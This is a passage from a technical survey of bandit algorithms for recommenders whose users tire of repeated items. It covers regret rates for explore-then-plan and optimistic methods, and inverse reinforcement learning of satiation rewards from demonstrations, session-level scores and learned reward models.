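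The exploration loss grows with N, while the planning loss shrinks. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives an N proportional to K^(1/3)T^(2/3), and a total loss of the same order. At this N, the planning loss is exactly twice the exploration loss.

Explore-Estimate-Plan sets N to T^(2/3) whatever the number of arms. The second term is then of order √K × T^(2/3), which matches the paper's Theorem 5 up to a logarithm. For windows of up to T^(2/3) steps and a large enough T, the theorem bounds the regret at order √K × T^(2/3) × log T. The logarithm appears because the proof requires accurate estimates with probability 1 − T^(−1/3). When the estimates are inaccurate, the system may lose a constant amount at every step, but this adds only order T^(2/3) to the expected regret.

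Increasing N with K would reduce the factor from √K to K^(1/3), which is a drop from 2.2 to 1.7 for five arms and from 7.1 to 3.7 for 50. The exact length matters less. By the formula above, exploring twice as long as the best N raises the total by 14%, and exploring half as long raises it by 11%.

The rate describes the worst case, in which the planning loss shrinks as slowly as the forecast error. Small errors often leave the plan unchanged, as the four-step example showed. If the true parameters are far from every threshold where the best plan changes, the chance of a wrong plan falls exponentially with the number of pulls per arm, so exploring for a multiple of K log T steps would be enough. The distance to the nearest threshold is unknown in advance, but the system could apply the stopping rule based on the distance to degeneracy.

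### The simulation

Liu and colleagues ran the algorithm on their five simulated arms with seven horizons from 60 to 400 steps and windows of 2, 5, 8 and 10 steps. They averaged the regret over 20 runs and plotted it against T on log-log axes. The fitted lines have slopes close to 2/3. A further test extended the horizon to 800 steps, with five runs per point.

This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for it. The algorithm explores for about T^(2/3) steps, and each of these steps loses a roughly constant amount of reward once an arm has settled, so exploration alone would produce a slope near 2/3. The horizons are also far below the range that the proof covers. The bound on the estimation error applies only after more than 1.5 million pulls of an arm, which with five arms requires a horizon of more than 20 billion steps. At T = 60, each arm gets only three to five pulls. The test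 includes no competing algorithm, so it does not show whether another way of exploring would have collected more reward.

### Regret that starts from the learner's own state

Theorem 5 uses w-step lookahead regret, from *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019), rather than regret against the best plan for the whole horizon. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder study arms whose reward depends on the time since the last pull. They point out that one early mistake can put a learner and its benchmark in very different states for a long time, so comparing the learner with the benchmark's own path may punish early mistakes severely. They instead restart the benchmark at regular intervals from the learner's current state.

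The regret calculation for the rebounding bandit splits the horizon into windows of w steps. The benchmark starts each window with the satiation the learner has caused, then follows the best fixed plan under the true parameters for the next w steps. Regret is the benchmark's expected reward minus the learner's, summed over windows. With w = 1 this is called instantaneous regret, and with w = T it is the ordinary comparison with the best fixed plan.

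Regret understates lasting harm when the benchmark restarts from the learner's current state. Suppose we pair the earlier arm, with b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, with a second arm that always gives 1.4. A learner that plays the first arm at every step eventually earns 0, while the best regular schedule earns 1.79 per step. The one-step regret is only 1.4 per step, because the benchmark starts with a listener already heavily satiated with the first arm, and the best it can do is switch to the second.

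A learner can have no lookahead regret and still lose reward steadily. With the correct parameters, the greedy policy has zero one-step regret by definition, but it loses about 9 units per 100 steps in this example. Planning four steps at a time with the same parameters has zero four-step regret and loses about 4 units per 100 steps.

Longer windows limit this problem. In the recovering bandit, let z be the number of steps after which further rest no longer changes an arm's reward. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder prove that if q is a multiple of the best stationary policy's period, planning in windows of z + q steps earns at least a share q/(z + q) of that policy's reward over a long horizon. When q = 3z meets this condition, a window of 4z steps earns at least 75% of that reward.

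For the rebounding bandit, the argument behind the bound on lookahead planning leads to a similar result, by a calculation that is not in the paper. The difference in satiation at the end of each window costs at most λγ/(1−γ)² later on. Adding this amount for every window gives

full-horizon regret ≤ lookahead regret + ⌈T/w⌉ × λγ/(1−γ)²,

up to a constant for noise left over from exploration, with the largest λ and γ among the arms. If w is at least T^(1/3), the extra term is at most of order T^(2/3). Explore-Estimate-Plan then has the same rate against the best fixed plan for the whole horizon. For T = 1,000 this means a window of 10 steps, which the solver handled quickly in the planning tests. With a window that stays fixed as T grows, the extra term grows in proportion to T, and the theorem no longer rules out a steady loss.

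### Listeners who leave for good

The calculation above assumes that users recover. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies users who may never come back. Each user has a hidden type that determines how likely they are to click on each category of content. A user always stays after a click but leaves with some probability after a recommendation they don't click, and the system then moves on to the next user. An exploratory recommendation can therefore lose all the clicks that the user would have given later.

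Lookahead regret would leave out most of this loss. If a listener cancels at step 50 of a planned 400, every later window starts with no listener, so the benchmark earns no reward there either. With w = 10, the regret includes at most ten of the 350 lost listening steps.

Exploring by repetition is particularly risky for such a service. With five arms and T = 400, Explore-Estimate-Plan plays each song about 11 times in a row, for a total of about 54 plays. If each play carried a 1% chance that the listener leaves, about 42% of listeners would leave before the system made its first plan.

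Ben-Porat and colleagues count the lost clicks by treating each user's total number of clicks as a single reward. Their algorithm gives each candidate policy an upper confidence bound, which is its average total so far plus a margin for uncertainty. Each new user gets the policy with the highest bound. The margin has to allow for occasional very large totals because the length of a visit is random.

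With one type of user, the best policy always recommends the same category. With two types, it may be better to switch categories after several clicks, since a user who hasn't left by then is more likely to be one type than the other. For one type, and for two types with two categories, the regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. T counts users, not steps, so the rate is not comparable with Theorem 5. The model has no satiation, but its results suggest exploring a little with many listeners instead of a lot with one, provided that the listeners are alike enough to pool.

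### Is T^(2/3) unavoidable?

Liu and colleagues give two reasons to expect their regret to be of order T^(2/3). The first is that algorithms that explore and then commit have the same rate in the classical bandit. This explains the rate of their algorithm, but other algorithms for the classical bandit achieve √T by continuing to learn while they collect rewards.

Their second reason is a lower bound from *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014). The paper lets expected rewards change over time in any way, as long as the total variation (the sum over time of the largest change in any arm's expected reward) stays within a budget V. It proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) against a benchmark that always pulls the arm with the highest current expected reward.

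The proof divides the horizon into batches of D steps. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm has an expected reward of 1/2 + ε and the others have 1/2. If ε is about 1/√D, no learner can reliably find the better arm before the batch ends, so it loses about εD = √D per batch and T/√D in total. The rewards can change by ε between batches, so their total variation is about εT/D = T/D^(3/2). This stays constant as T grows if D is about T^(2/3), which makes the total loss about T^(2/3) as well.

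This argument depends on the random draws, which make everything learned in one batch useless in the next. In the rebounding bandit, γ and λ never change, so each pull can improve estimates that stay useful for the rest of the horizon. The rewards do change, but in response to the system's own pulls and according to a rule it can learn.

The lower bound from Besbes and colleagues also can't explain the T^(2/3) guarantee for rebounding bandits, because it would contradict that guarantee if it applied. Under almost any sequence of pulls, some arm's expected reward changes substantially at nearly every step, so the variation grows in proportion to T. Besbes and colleagues show that when the variation budget grows this fast, regret must also grow in proportion to T. Their bound doesn't apply here because it concerns the hardest problems in a large class, and the rebounding bandit is not one of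 them. Liu and colleagues leave the exact lower bound for their model open.

In a recovering bandit, rewards depend on past pulls, but this does not force a slower rate. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder describe each arm's recovery by an unknown curve and keep a probability distribution over the possible curves. Every few steps, their algorithm picks the sequence of pulls with the highest upper confidence bound, then updates the distribution using the observed rewards. It has no separate exploration phase. For smooth curves, its lookahead regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, averaged over curves drawn from the assumed distribution. Recovering bandits are easier than satiation problems in one respect, because the system always knows how long each arm has rested but cannot observe satiation.

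### Learning after every block

The faster rate is still achievable when satiation is hidden. Hwang and colleagues use the hidden-state model of Choi and colleagues, in which the effect of past actions fades by a factor of about ρ per step. Choi and colleagues' method explores first and has regret of order T^(2/3). Hwang and colleagues' algorithm, Block-OFUL, combines the repeated blocks described earlier with optimism, which means choosing whatever would be best if the uncertain estimates turned out favorably.

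As before, a block has m + L steps, and only the last L rewards count towards its value. Each unknown coefficient multiplies the product of one entry of the current action and one entry of a past action, up to m steps back, as in Choi and colleagues' regression. If each action is a vector of p numbers, there are d = p²m coefficients. A block therefore acts like a single arm whose value is linear in these coefficients.

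Before each block, the algorithm has an estimate θ̂ of the coefficients and a matrix V that records which combinations of actions it has tried. It scores every possible block by

Σ_j [φ_j · θ̂ + r × √(φ_jᵀV⁻¹φ_j)],

where j runs over the last L steps, φ_j lists the products of actions at step j, and r sets the width of the confidence margin. The first term is the forecast reward. The second is a bonus, which is large for combinations that the algorithm has rarely tried. The algorithm plays the block with the highest score, adds its last L rewards to the regression, and scores all the blocks again.

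This removes the need for a separate exploration phase. With high probability, every block's true value is at most its score. The chosen block has the highest score, so its loss compared with the best block is at most twice its bonus. A block with a large bonus may be poor, but playing it adds data about those combinations, which shrinks the bonus. The sum of the square-root terms over the horizon grows only like √(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

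#### Noise that outlasts a block

The proof must handle noise from before the block, which still affects the hidden state. The algorithm chose the block using earlier rewards, which carry information about this noise, so the choice and the noise are correlated. The usual results for regression with adaptive choices assume no such correlation. Hwang and colleagues bound the old noise for all possible blocks at once, using the fact that it fades by a factor of about ρ^m during the first m steps. They set m to log T/(2 log(1/ρ)), which makes this factor 1/√T. For ρ = 0.8 and T = 10,000, m is about 21.

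The resulting regret is of order

[p^(3/2)/log(1/ρ)^(5/4) + p²/log(1/ρ)] × √T,

up to logarithmic factors. The benchmark is the best fixed plan for the entire horizon, starting from a fresh state, so any lasting harm from earlier choices counts in full. This is stricter than lookahead regret with short windows. It is still a comparison with fixed plans, and Hwang and colleagues leave feedback policies to future work.

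#### Does the result cover rebounding bandits?

Hwang and colleagues do not make this connection, but a direct check suggests that it holds. Each action can be written as a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the chosen arm and 0 elsewhere. The hidden levels are the arms' satiation levels, which fade independently, and ρ is the largest γ.

Base rewards need an extra hidden level, because every reward in the general model comes from the hidden state. This level equals the sum of the previous action's entries and fades completely after one step. The system pulls exactly one arm at each step, so the level is 1 from the second step onwards, and multiplying it by b gives the base reward. Only the first reward lacks its base, which changes any total by at most a constant. The noise in satiation satisfies the theorem's assumptions, including the condition that it starts only after an arm's first pull.

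The √T rate should therefore hold for rebounding bandits, and no lower bound of order T^(2/3) can hold against the best fixed plan. Liu and colleagues describe the obstacle that unevenly spaced pulls do not fit a single regression line. The method avoids this by estimating a separate coefficient for every gap.

At realistic horizons the advantage is less clear. The bound grows like K², compared with √K for Explore-Estimate-Plan. If the other factors were equal, K²√T would fall below √K × T^(2/3) only after K⁹ steps, about 2 million for five arms. For five arms and ρ = 0.8, the paper's formula for L is positive only from about 660,000 steps. Much of the dependence on K comes from coefficients for the arms' effects on one another, which the rebounding bandit doesn't have. Keeping only K base rewards and Km penalties should reduce K² to K.

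The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the highest-scoring block exactly. This is harder than planning with known parameters, because the bonus adds square roots to the objective. To set m and r, the algorithm also needs bounds on the noise and on how slowly the effects fade.

#### The experiments

Hwang and colleagues compare Block-OFUL with Choi and colleagues' method in two simulations, each with four hidden levels and three ±1 entries in each action. The slowest effect retains 95% of its value per step in one simulation and 30% in the other. Choi and colleagues' method explores for 120 steps in both. Block-OFUL accumulates reward faster in both, and its lead grows over time when effects fade slowly.

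The comparison supports learning throughout the interaction, but it doesn't test the √T rate because it reports cumulative reward at a fixed setting, not how regret changes with the horizon. The exploration length is 120 steps for two very different systems, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap. In the slow system, the algorithm uses m = 8, although about 66% of the slowest effect remains after eight steps. The theorem would require m = 67 even at T = 1,000. The algorithm still performs well there, which suggests that the method can work with a much shorter memory than the proof requires. Each block in that system has 44 steps and 2^132 possible versions, too many to check one by one.

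### Exploring enough for a statistical test

Some services need their data for more than planning. A trial of health messages, for example, should help each participant and also test whether the messages work for people in general. An algorithm that quickly settles on the best message for each person may collect too little data on the other messages for that test.

Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, address this problem in a model where a message loses its effect with repetition and regains it with rest. They treat the rule by which each person's state changes, including the equivalent of γ, as known, but the messages' effects and the participants' starting states as unknown.

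Their algorithm uses Thompson sampling. At each step it samples every arm's unknown parameters from the current posterior and plays the arm that is best under those values. Its regret over T steps is at most of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The proof compares each choice with the best arm in the state the algorithm has reached, so the bound covers only one-step regret and excludes reward lost to earlier overuse.

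To support a test, the algorithm gives every arm at least a minimum probability p_min at every step. Suppose P people take part, and the trial compares K − 1 messages with sending nothing. To detect an effect of size Δ, Li and colleagues require

p_min ≥ (1/T) × [(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) + 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/(PΔ²)],

in units where the effect enters the reward directly. Here σ² is the variance of a single reward, and z₁ and z₂ are normal quantiles set by the permitted rates of false positives and missed effects. The second term is the usual sample-size calculation, divided among the participants. The first is the price of not knowing each person's starting state, whose fading influence is hard to separate from the message's effect.

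One of the paper's simulations has 15 participants, three arms, 90 steps and Δ = 1. It limits false positives to 5% and sets power, the chance of detecting a real effect, at 80%. For a participant with γ = 0.9 and σ = 1.5, direct calculation gives p_min = 0.25, so the system can choose the best arm at most 51% of the time. With γ = 0.5, p_min falls to 0.07 and the system can choose the best arm up to 86% of the time.

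In Li and colleagues' formula for p_min, only the second term shrinks as more people join. With γ = 0.9 and 90 steps, p_min stays above 0.21 however many people take part, so the loss from this minimum does not become negligible, as Li and colleagues write that it does. A longer trial lowers p_min, because the required number of pulls per arm, T × p_min, does not depend on the trial length T. Over a long horizon, this is far less exploration than T^(2/3), but there is also less to estimate, because the satiation dynamics are already known.

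In the simulation, the versions with a minimum probability achieved power above 0.9 with less regret than choosing arms at random. Without the minimum, regret was even lower, but power fell below the 0.9 required for each comparison. A second simulation, fitted to a trial of messages encouraging office workers to stand or walk, showed the same pattern.

The derivation of p_min treats the times when each arm is played as fixed, but the algorithm chooses them based on earlier rewards. This can bias the estimates, so the formula is safer as a guide to trial size than as an exact guarantee.

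A wrong γ would be more serious. The office simulation does not test this case because it estimates the dynamics from data and then treats the estimates as exact. Suppose a message has no effect beyond satiation, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, but the analyst assumes γ = 0.6. Under constant use, the true loss to satiation settles at 1, while the model predicts 1.5. The analyst would then mistake the 0.5 difference for a benefit of the message. That is larger than the effect of 0.4 the office simulation was designed to detect, and recruiting more participants would make the false result look more certain.

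## Learning rewards from demonstrations and from whole-trajectory scores

The estimators so far need a reward for every pull, but many services record less. A log may show which songs a listener chose without any ratings, or it may have one rating for a whole evening of music. A planner can learn about satiation from either kind of data, although it may not be able to recover all the parameters.

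### Why many rewards explain the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's choices, assuming the expert chooses well. The expert might be a listener picking songs or a DJ who knows the audience.

Many reward functions usually explain the same policy. If every song always gave the same reward, any sequence would be optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with whatever the expert does. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, therefore study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt their results to tasks with a fixed number of steps T. A reward function is then feasible exactly when it has the form

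r_t(s,a) = V_t(s) − Σ P(s′|s,a)V_{t+1}(s′) − A_t(s,a) × [1 if the expert never chooses a in state s, otherwise 0].

V_t(s) is the expert's expected total reward from state s onwards. A_t(s,a), which is at least 0, is the loss from choosing a once and then following the expert. (Lindner and colleagues print a plus sign before the sum, but the first line of their proof has the correct minus.)

Any V and any nonnegative A give a feasible reward. Changing V moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which policy is best. The demonstrations don't determine the size of A because they show which actions the expert avoided, but not how bad those actions would have been.

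### From estimation errors to planning loss

An observer usually has to estimate both the transition probabilities P and the expert's policy π. The error-propagation theorem of Metelli and colleagues limits how much this distorts the feasible set. In the version by Lindner and colleagues, for every feasible reward r there is a reward r̂, feasible under the estimates P̂ and π̂, with

|r_t(s,a) − r̂_t(s,a)| ≤ A_t(s,a)|π_t(a|s) − π̂_t(a|s)| + Σ V_{t+1}(s′)|P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)|.

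The proof keeps V and A fixed and replaces P and π with their estimates. Both V and A are at most the largest possible reward times the number of remaining steps.

The first term is too small when the estimated policy is random. Suppose an expert always picks song 1, which gives 1, over song 2, which gives 0, and the estimated policy gives song 2 a 10% chance. A reward that makes this policy optimal must value both songs equally, so it is off by at least 0.5 for one of them, but the bound is only 0.1. The original theorem avoids this problem because its first term equals the whole of A whenever the estimated policy includes an action that the expert never takes, and is zero otherwise. The observer only has to identify one of the expert's actions in each state to remove this term, but must identify all of them to guarantee the reverse, that every estimated reward is close to some truly feasible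 one.

Lindner and colleagues then bound the planning loss. Let η_t(s,a) be the probability that the best policy chooses a in state s at step t, and η̂_t(s,a) the same probability for the policy that is best under r̂. Then

planning loss ≤ Σ_t Σ_{s,a} [η_t(s,a) − η̂_t(s,a)] × [r_t(s,a) − r̂_t(s,a)].

This is the same argument as the earlier one for fixed plans. Reward errors in states that neither policy visits do not add to the loss. If every reward estimate is within ε of the true value, the loss is at most 2Tε.

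Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer knows the expert's policy, and the transition errors in any state add up to at most ε_P. Then the reward error at step t is at most (T − t)ε_P. The loss is at most T(T − 1)ε_P, which grows quadratically with the horizon T, as in the simulation lemma.

This calculation assumes that the planner uses the true transitions. If it plans with the same wrong transitions used to infer the reward, the errors can cancel completely, because r̂ makes the estimated expert policy optimal in that model. But copying the expert would produce the same plan. An inferred reward is most useful when something changes, such as the catalogue, and the expert's old choices no longer apply.

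For that case, Metelli and colleagues need the strong assumption that every reward that explains the expert in the old environment also explains what the expert would do in the new one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for a wide class of behavioral models, data from one environment cannot guarantee the right policy under different transitions.

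General sample-size bounds are discouraging for satiation because they grow with the number of states. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Lindner and colleagues' upper bound is about T⁵SA/ε² samples. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that estimating the feasible set to accuracy ε takes at least about T³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples. If there are five songs and the state is the list of the last five pulls, S is already 3,125, so a service would have to exploit the structure of satiation rather than treat every history separately.

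### When the songs are identical

Now suppose the expert demonstrates with songs that share the same b, λ and γ. As shown earlier, without noise the best plan cycles through them for every positive γ and λ. A log of 10,000 perfect cycles therefore fits γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 equally well. It even fits λ = 0, under which every order is equally good.

The bound in the general theorem can be zero even when this ambiguity remains. If the state is the list of past pulls, the observer knows the transitions exactly, so the second term is zero. If the observer also knows the expert's choice after every history, the first term is zero too. A bound of zero guarantees that the observer has found the right set of rewards, but that set still contains every positive λ.

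The expert's choices after unusual histories would reveal something about γ. Suppose the observer plays song A twice and song B once, then lets the expert continue. The satiation levels are γ² + γ³ for A and γ for B, so the expert picks A if γ is below 0.618 and B if it is above. Other histories have other thresholds, and enough of them would narrow γ down. But an optimal expert never plays A, A, B, so this history doesn't appear in the log. The choices can't identify λ after any history, because λ multiplies both levels equally and cancels when they are compared.

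None of this matters while the service offers only the old songs, since any estimate leads to the same cycle. It matters once a different song arrives. Suppose there are two old songs with b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, and a new song always gives 2.3. Even if the service somehow knows b and λ, the demonstrations leave γ open. A direct calculation of the best regular schedule under each assumption gives:

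| Assumed γ | Steps between plays of each old song | True average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 (the new song is never played) | 2.00 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 4 | 2.55 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 2.35 |

More demonstrations of the old kind would not help the service choose between these rows. The service also cannot learn b from them, because the expert plays exactly one old song at every step, and raising b by the same amount for every old song would not change the expert's choices.

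### Varying what the expert can choose from

Choices become more informative when the alternatives change. In the earlier four-step problem, the first arm has b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, and the second always gives 1. The best plan is to pull the first arm at steps 1 and 4. This is true for any γ between 0.457 and 0.874, so repeated demonstrations of this problem cannot narrow that range.

When the second arm's reward is 0.8, the expert still pulls the first arm twice, which implies λ(γ + γ²) > 2.2. When it is 0.7, the expert adds a third pull, so λ(γ + γ²) < 2.3. If λ is known to be 3, γ must lie between 0.492 and 0.508.

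If λ is also unknown, two more problems let us estimate it separately from γ. The expert pulls the first arm twice when the alternative gives 2.6 but only once when it gives 2.65, so λγ³ is between 0.35 and 0.40. Together, the four demonstrations put γ between 0.474 and 0.527 and λ between 2.73 and 3.30, without any ratings. But the calculation assumes that we know b and the alternative's reward, and that the expert always chooses correctly, even when the difference is only a few hundredths.

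General results also favor variety, but in the transitions rather than the alternatives. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two experts with the same reward can be enough to learn a reward that transfers to any transitions, provided that the experts' environments differ sufficiently.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environments the expert demonstrates in. Their algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate, then requests demonstrations in the environment that would add the most information. In their experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines.

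### Experts who make mistakes

An expert who always picks the best option shows only which option is best. If the expert sometimes picks a slightly worse option, and rarely a much worse one, the choice frequencies also show how much the options differ. Entropy-regularized models describe this behavior by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the expected total reward after taking the action and the temperature β sets how random the choices are.

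This removes much of the ambiguity about identical songs. Suppose one pull remains and there are three songs with λ = 3 and γ = 0.5. One is fresh, one had its only play two steps ago, and one had its only play on the previous step. With β = 1, the odds of choosing the fresh song over the most recent one are e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. Against the song from two steps ago, they are e^0.75, or about 2.1 to 1. The logarithms of these odds are λγ/β and λγ²/β, so dividing the second by the first gives γ = 0.5. The observer then knows λ/β, but needs the temperature β to find λ. The common base reward still can't be learned, because it doesn't affect the odds.

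Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze such experts when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n with n demonstrations. They also prove a matching lower bound, so this rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, when the model is correct and the transitions are deterministic. In this measure of error, combinations of weights count more when the expert's behavior depends on them more strongly, and combinations that don't affect behavior don't count.

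Villin and colleagues obtain a planning loss of order 1/n, up to logarithms, in the environments available for demonstrations. The loss shrinks faster than the parameter error for the same reason as in linear control. In other environments, a bias may remain no matter how many demonstrations there are. For satiation, the level of b is an example, because we cannot learn how the old songs compare with a new one from demonstrations that include only the old songs.

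*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for a least-squares version that accounts for dependence between successive observations. This matters when the data are one long record of a listener's choices.

#### Several experts of different quality

Another approach also learns from experts known to be suboptimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes one optimal expert and several others, each with a known upper limit on how much reward they lose. If a weaker expert takes an action that the optimal expert avoids, yet loses little reward overall, the action can't be very bad. This limits A, which the optimal expert's choices alone do not. A weaker expert is most informative when it behaves very differently from the optimal one but performs almost as well.

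For two identical songs and four steps, the optimal order is A, B, A, B. Suppose a second demonstrator plays A, A, B, B, and we know that this loses at most 2 units compared with the optimal order. The exact loss is 2λγ(1 − γ), so λγ(1 − γ) can be at most 1, which rules out λ = 5 with γ = 0.5. It doesn't rule out λ = 0, because an upper limit on the loss only limits how much harm repetition could do and can't show that it does any. If we knew the exact loss, which is 1.5 in this example, we would have an equation linking λ and γ.

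The extra information also costs data. Poiani and colleagues show that estimating the smaller set of rewards is statistically harder than with one expert.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) find, for each demonstrator, the rewards under which that person falls short of optimal by no more than the stated limit. They then keep the rewards common to all of these sets. One guarantee requires some mixture of the demonstrators to behave almost optimally. Another requires no good demonstrator, only enough variety that under every seriously wrong reward at least one demonstrator would exceed their limit. They also construct cases in which two standard methods, one based on soft choices and one on ranking the demonstrators, stay wrong by a constant amount while the error bound for the new method becomes arbitrarily small.

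A constant reward still satisfies every upper limit on loss, because nobody loses anything under it, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules to exclude it. For a service, the obvious rule would be a minimum size for satiation, which even a few ratings could provide.

### One score for a whole session

Some services collect only one rating per session. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner that sees the states and actions of each session, but only the sum of its rewards.

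Let d_i count how often each state-action pair occurred in session i, and let Y_i be the total reward. If every pair has a fixed average reward, the expected total is d_i · r, where r lists these averages. The estimate r̂ minimizes

Σ_i (d_i · r − Y_i)² + κ‖r‖²,

where the small penalty κ keeps the solution unique. The estimate becomes accurate for combinations of rewards that the sessions vary. If two pairs always occur together, the data determine only their sum.

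With known transitions, an algorithm that plans optimistically has regret of order SAT√n over n sessions, up to logarithmic factors, but its plan is computationally hard to find. Thompson sampling is practical but raises the bound to (SA)^(3/2)T√n. If the transitions are also unknown, the bound is S²A^(3/2)T^(3/2)√n. The average loss per session still shrinks as 1/√n, so the lack of step rewards worsens the bounds only through their dependence on S, A and T.

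Those factors are so large that the first bound is informative only once n exceeds about (SA)², since no learner can lose more than T per session when step rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the state records which of five songs was chosen in each of the last five pulls, that is about 244 million sessions.

#### Which play gets the blame

Satiation makes it misleading to give each song one fixed reward, though doing so would avoid the large state space. Three consecutive plays of the arm with b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5 give 3, 1.5 and 0.75 on average, for a total of 5.25. A song that always gives 1.75 has the same total. If every session in the data has this form, the totals don't distinguish the two. A service that assumed the fixed reward would repeat the satiating song forever instead of playing an alternative worth 1.4. Its reward per step would fall towards 0, while a good schedule would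 earn 1.79.

A better solution uses the structure of satiation. A song's expected total is linear in b and the penalties for pairs of plays, as in the integer program, so the least-squares method still works if the service counts pairs of plays as well as individual plays. Five songs with ten possible gaps have 55 unknowns, compared with 15,625 for the full list of states and actions.

This works only if the sessions differ. For example, sessions of one, two and three consecutive plays have expected totals of 3, 4.5 and 5.25. The first total gives b = 3. The second total is 2b minus the penalty for adjacent plays, so that penalty is 1.5. The third total is 3b minus two adjacent penalties and one penalty for a gap of two, so the penalty for a gap of two is 0.75.

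These estimates are less precise because they are differences between totals. Suppose each play adds independent rating noise with variance η², and satiation adds none. With n sessions divided equally among the three lengths, the estimated penalty for a gap of two has variance 36η²/n. If the service recorded every rating in n sessions of three plays, it could subtract the third rating from the second in each session and average the differences, which would give a variance of 2η²/n. Matching that precision with whole-session scores therefore takes 18 times as many sessions.

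Session totals can't show at which step the listener's enjoyment fell. Each penalty comes from a pair of plays, and the service could assign it to the second play, where the listener feels it, or to the first, which caused it. Both assignments give the same total for every session, so the totals are enough for a fixed plan. They are not enough for a feedback policy, and neither is the regression on past pulls.

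The method also requires the score to be a sum of the rewards at each step. If a listener judges an evening mainly by its last few songs, early repeats would look harmless, and more sessions would not correct this.

### Low training error and high regret

A learned reward can also fail because the data cover the wrong plays. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies how much regret is possible when a reward model's average error on the training distribution is small. The error is averaged over the distribution itself, so the regret doesn't come from having too few samples.

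Their results show that if every state-action pair has a positive probability in the data, a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret. If the rarest pair has probability p and the average error is ε, no single reward can be off by more than ε/p, so the planning loss is at most 2Tε/p. But the average error may have to be very small. With 15,625 equally likely pairs, it must be below about 0.000003 for this bound to guarantee a loss below 0.1 per step.

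The negative result shows that, at a fixed level of average error, a reward model can still lead to a bad policy if the data rarely cover that policy. Suppose a policy has regret of at least L, and the state-action pairs it uses have a total probability below ε in the data. Then there is a reward model with average error below ε, relative to the range of rewards, whose optimal policy has regret of at least L. This model assigns the highest possible reward to those pairs and matches the true reward everywhere else. The bad policy is optimal under the model because it earns the highest reward at every step, and the average error stays below ε because the model is wrong on less than a share ε of the data.

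For satiation, the uncovered policy could be constant repetition. Suppose a service has played the arm with b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5 every third step, except that 1% of its recorded plays are immediate repeats. A flexible model predicts a reward of 3 for an immediate repeat, where the true average is about 1.3, but predicts every other reward correctly. Its average error over the recorded plays is about 0.017 points. If the alternative is worth 1.4, a planner that uses this model repeats the arm forever and eventually loses 1.79 points per step.

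Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures remain possible when the planner is penalized for departing from the policy that produced the data. If the penalty is too weak, a large enough error in the learned reward can outweigh it.

#### What limits the damage

The construction relies on a model that can be wrong about repeats and right about everything else. The linear satiation model can't be wrong about repeats alone, because the same γ and λ determine the reward after every gap. Suppose the data contain only settled plays of the same arm at three-step gaps, which give an average reward of 2.57. The incorrect values γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.41 also predict 2.57, so comparing averages can't reveal the error. Planning with these values results in a play every second step and a true average of 1.70, a loss of only 0.09 per step. The shared parameters no longer provide this protection if real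 satiation doesn't follow the linear model.

The other remedy is to collect data with better coverage. If the service tries its new plan on a few listeners, the second play gives about 1.5 instead of the predicted 3, and retraining on this data corrects the error. The model should then be tested with a new planner as well as the one it was trained with. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, find that learned reward models can fail when reused to train new policies from scratch. A music model might look accurate only because the original recommender never tried long runs of one song.

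Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of using demonstrations from one environment to plan in another. The standard way estimates the reward first and then treats it as exact, so any error in the estimate directly affects the plan's predicted values. The other solves for the reward and the new values together, which removes the first-order effect of that error. Both would give the same answer with unlimited data, and experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agree with the theory. But the error bounds assume that the data cover the states the new policy will visit, and the joint method also requires the original demonstrations to cover them.

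Coverage doesn't help if the ratings measure the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which people's rewards slightly mix what they want with what helps them get it, and optimizing these rewards leads to very poor results. A listener might similarly rate a filler song higher because it makes a favorite fresh again. If the planner also models satiation, it counts that benefit twice. Suppose this adds 0.75 to the rating of the alternative worth 1.4. The planner then plays the favorite every fourth step instead of every third, and the average falls from 1.79 to 1.75. The loss is small here because satiation always fades and no mistake is permanent.
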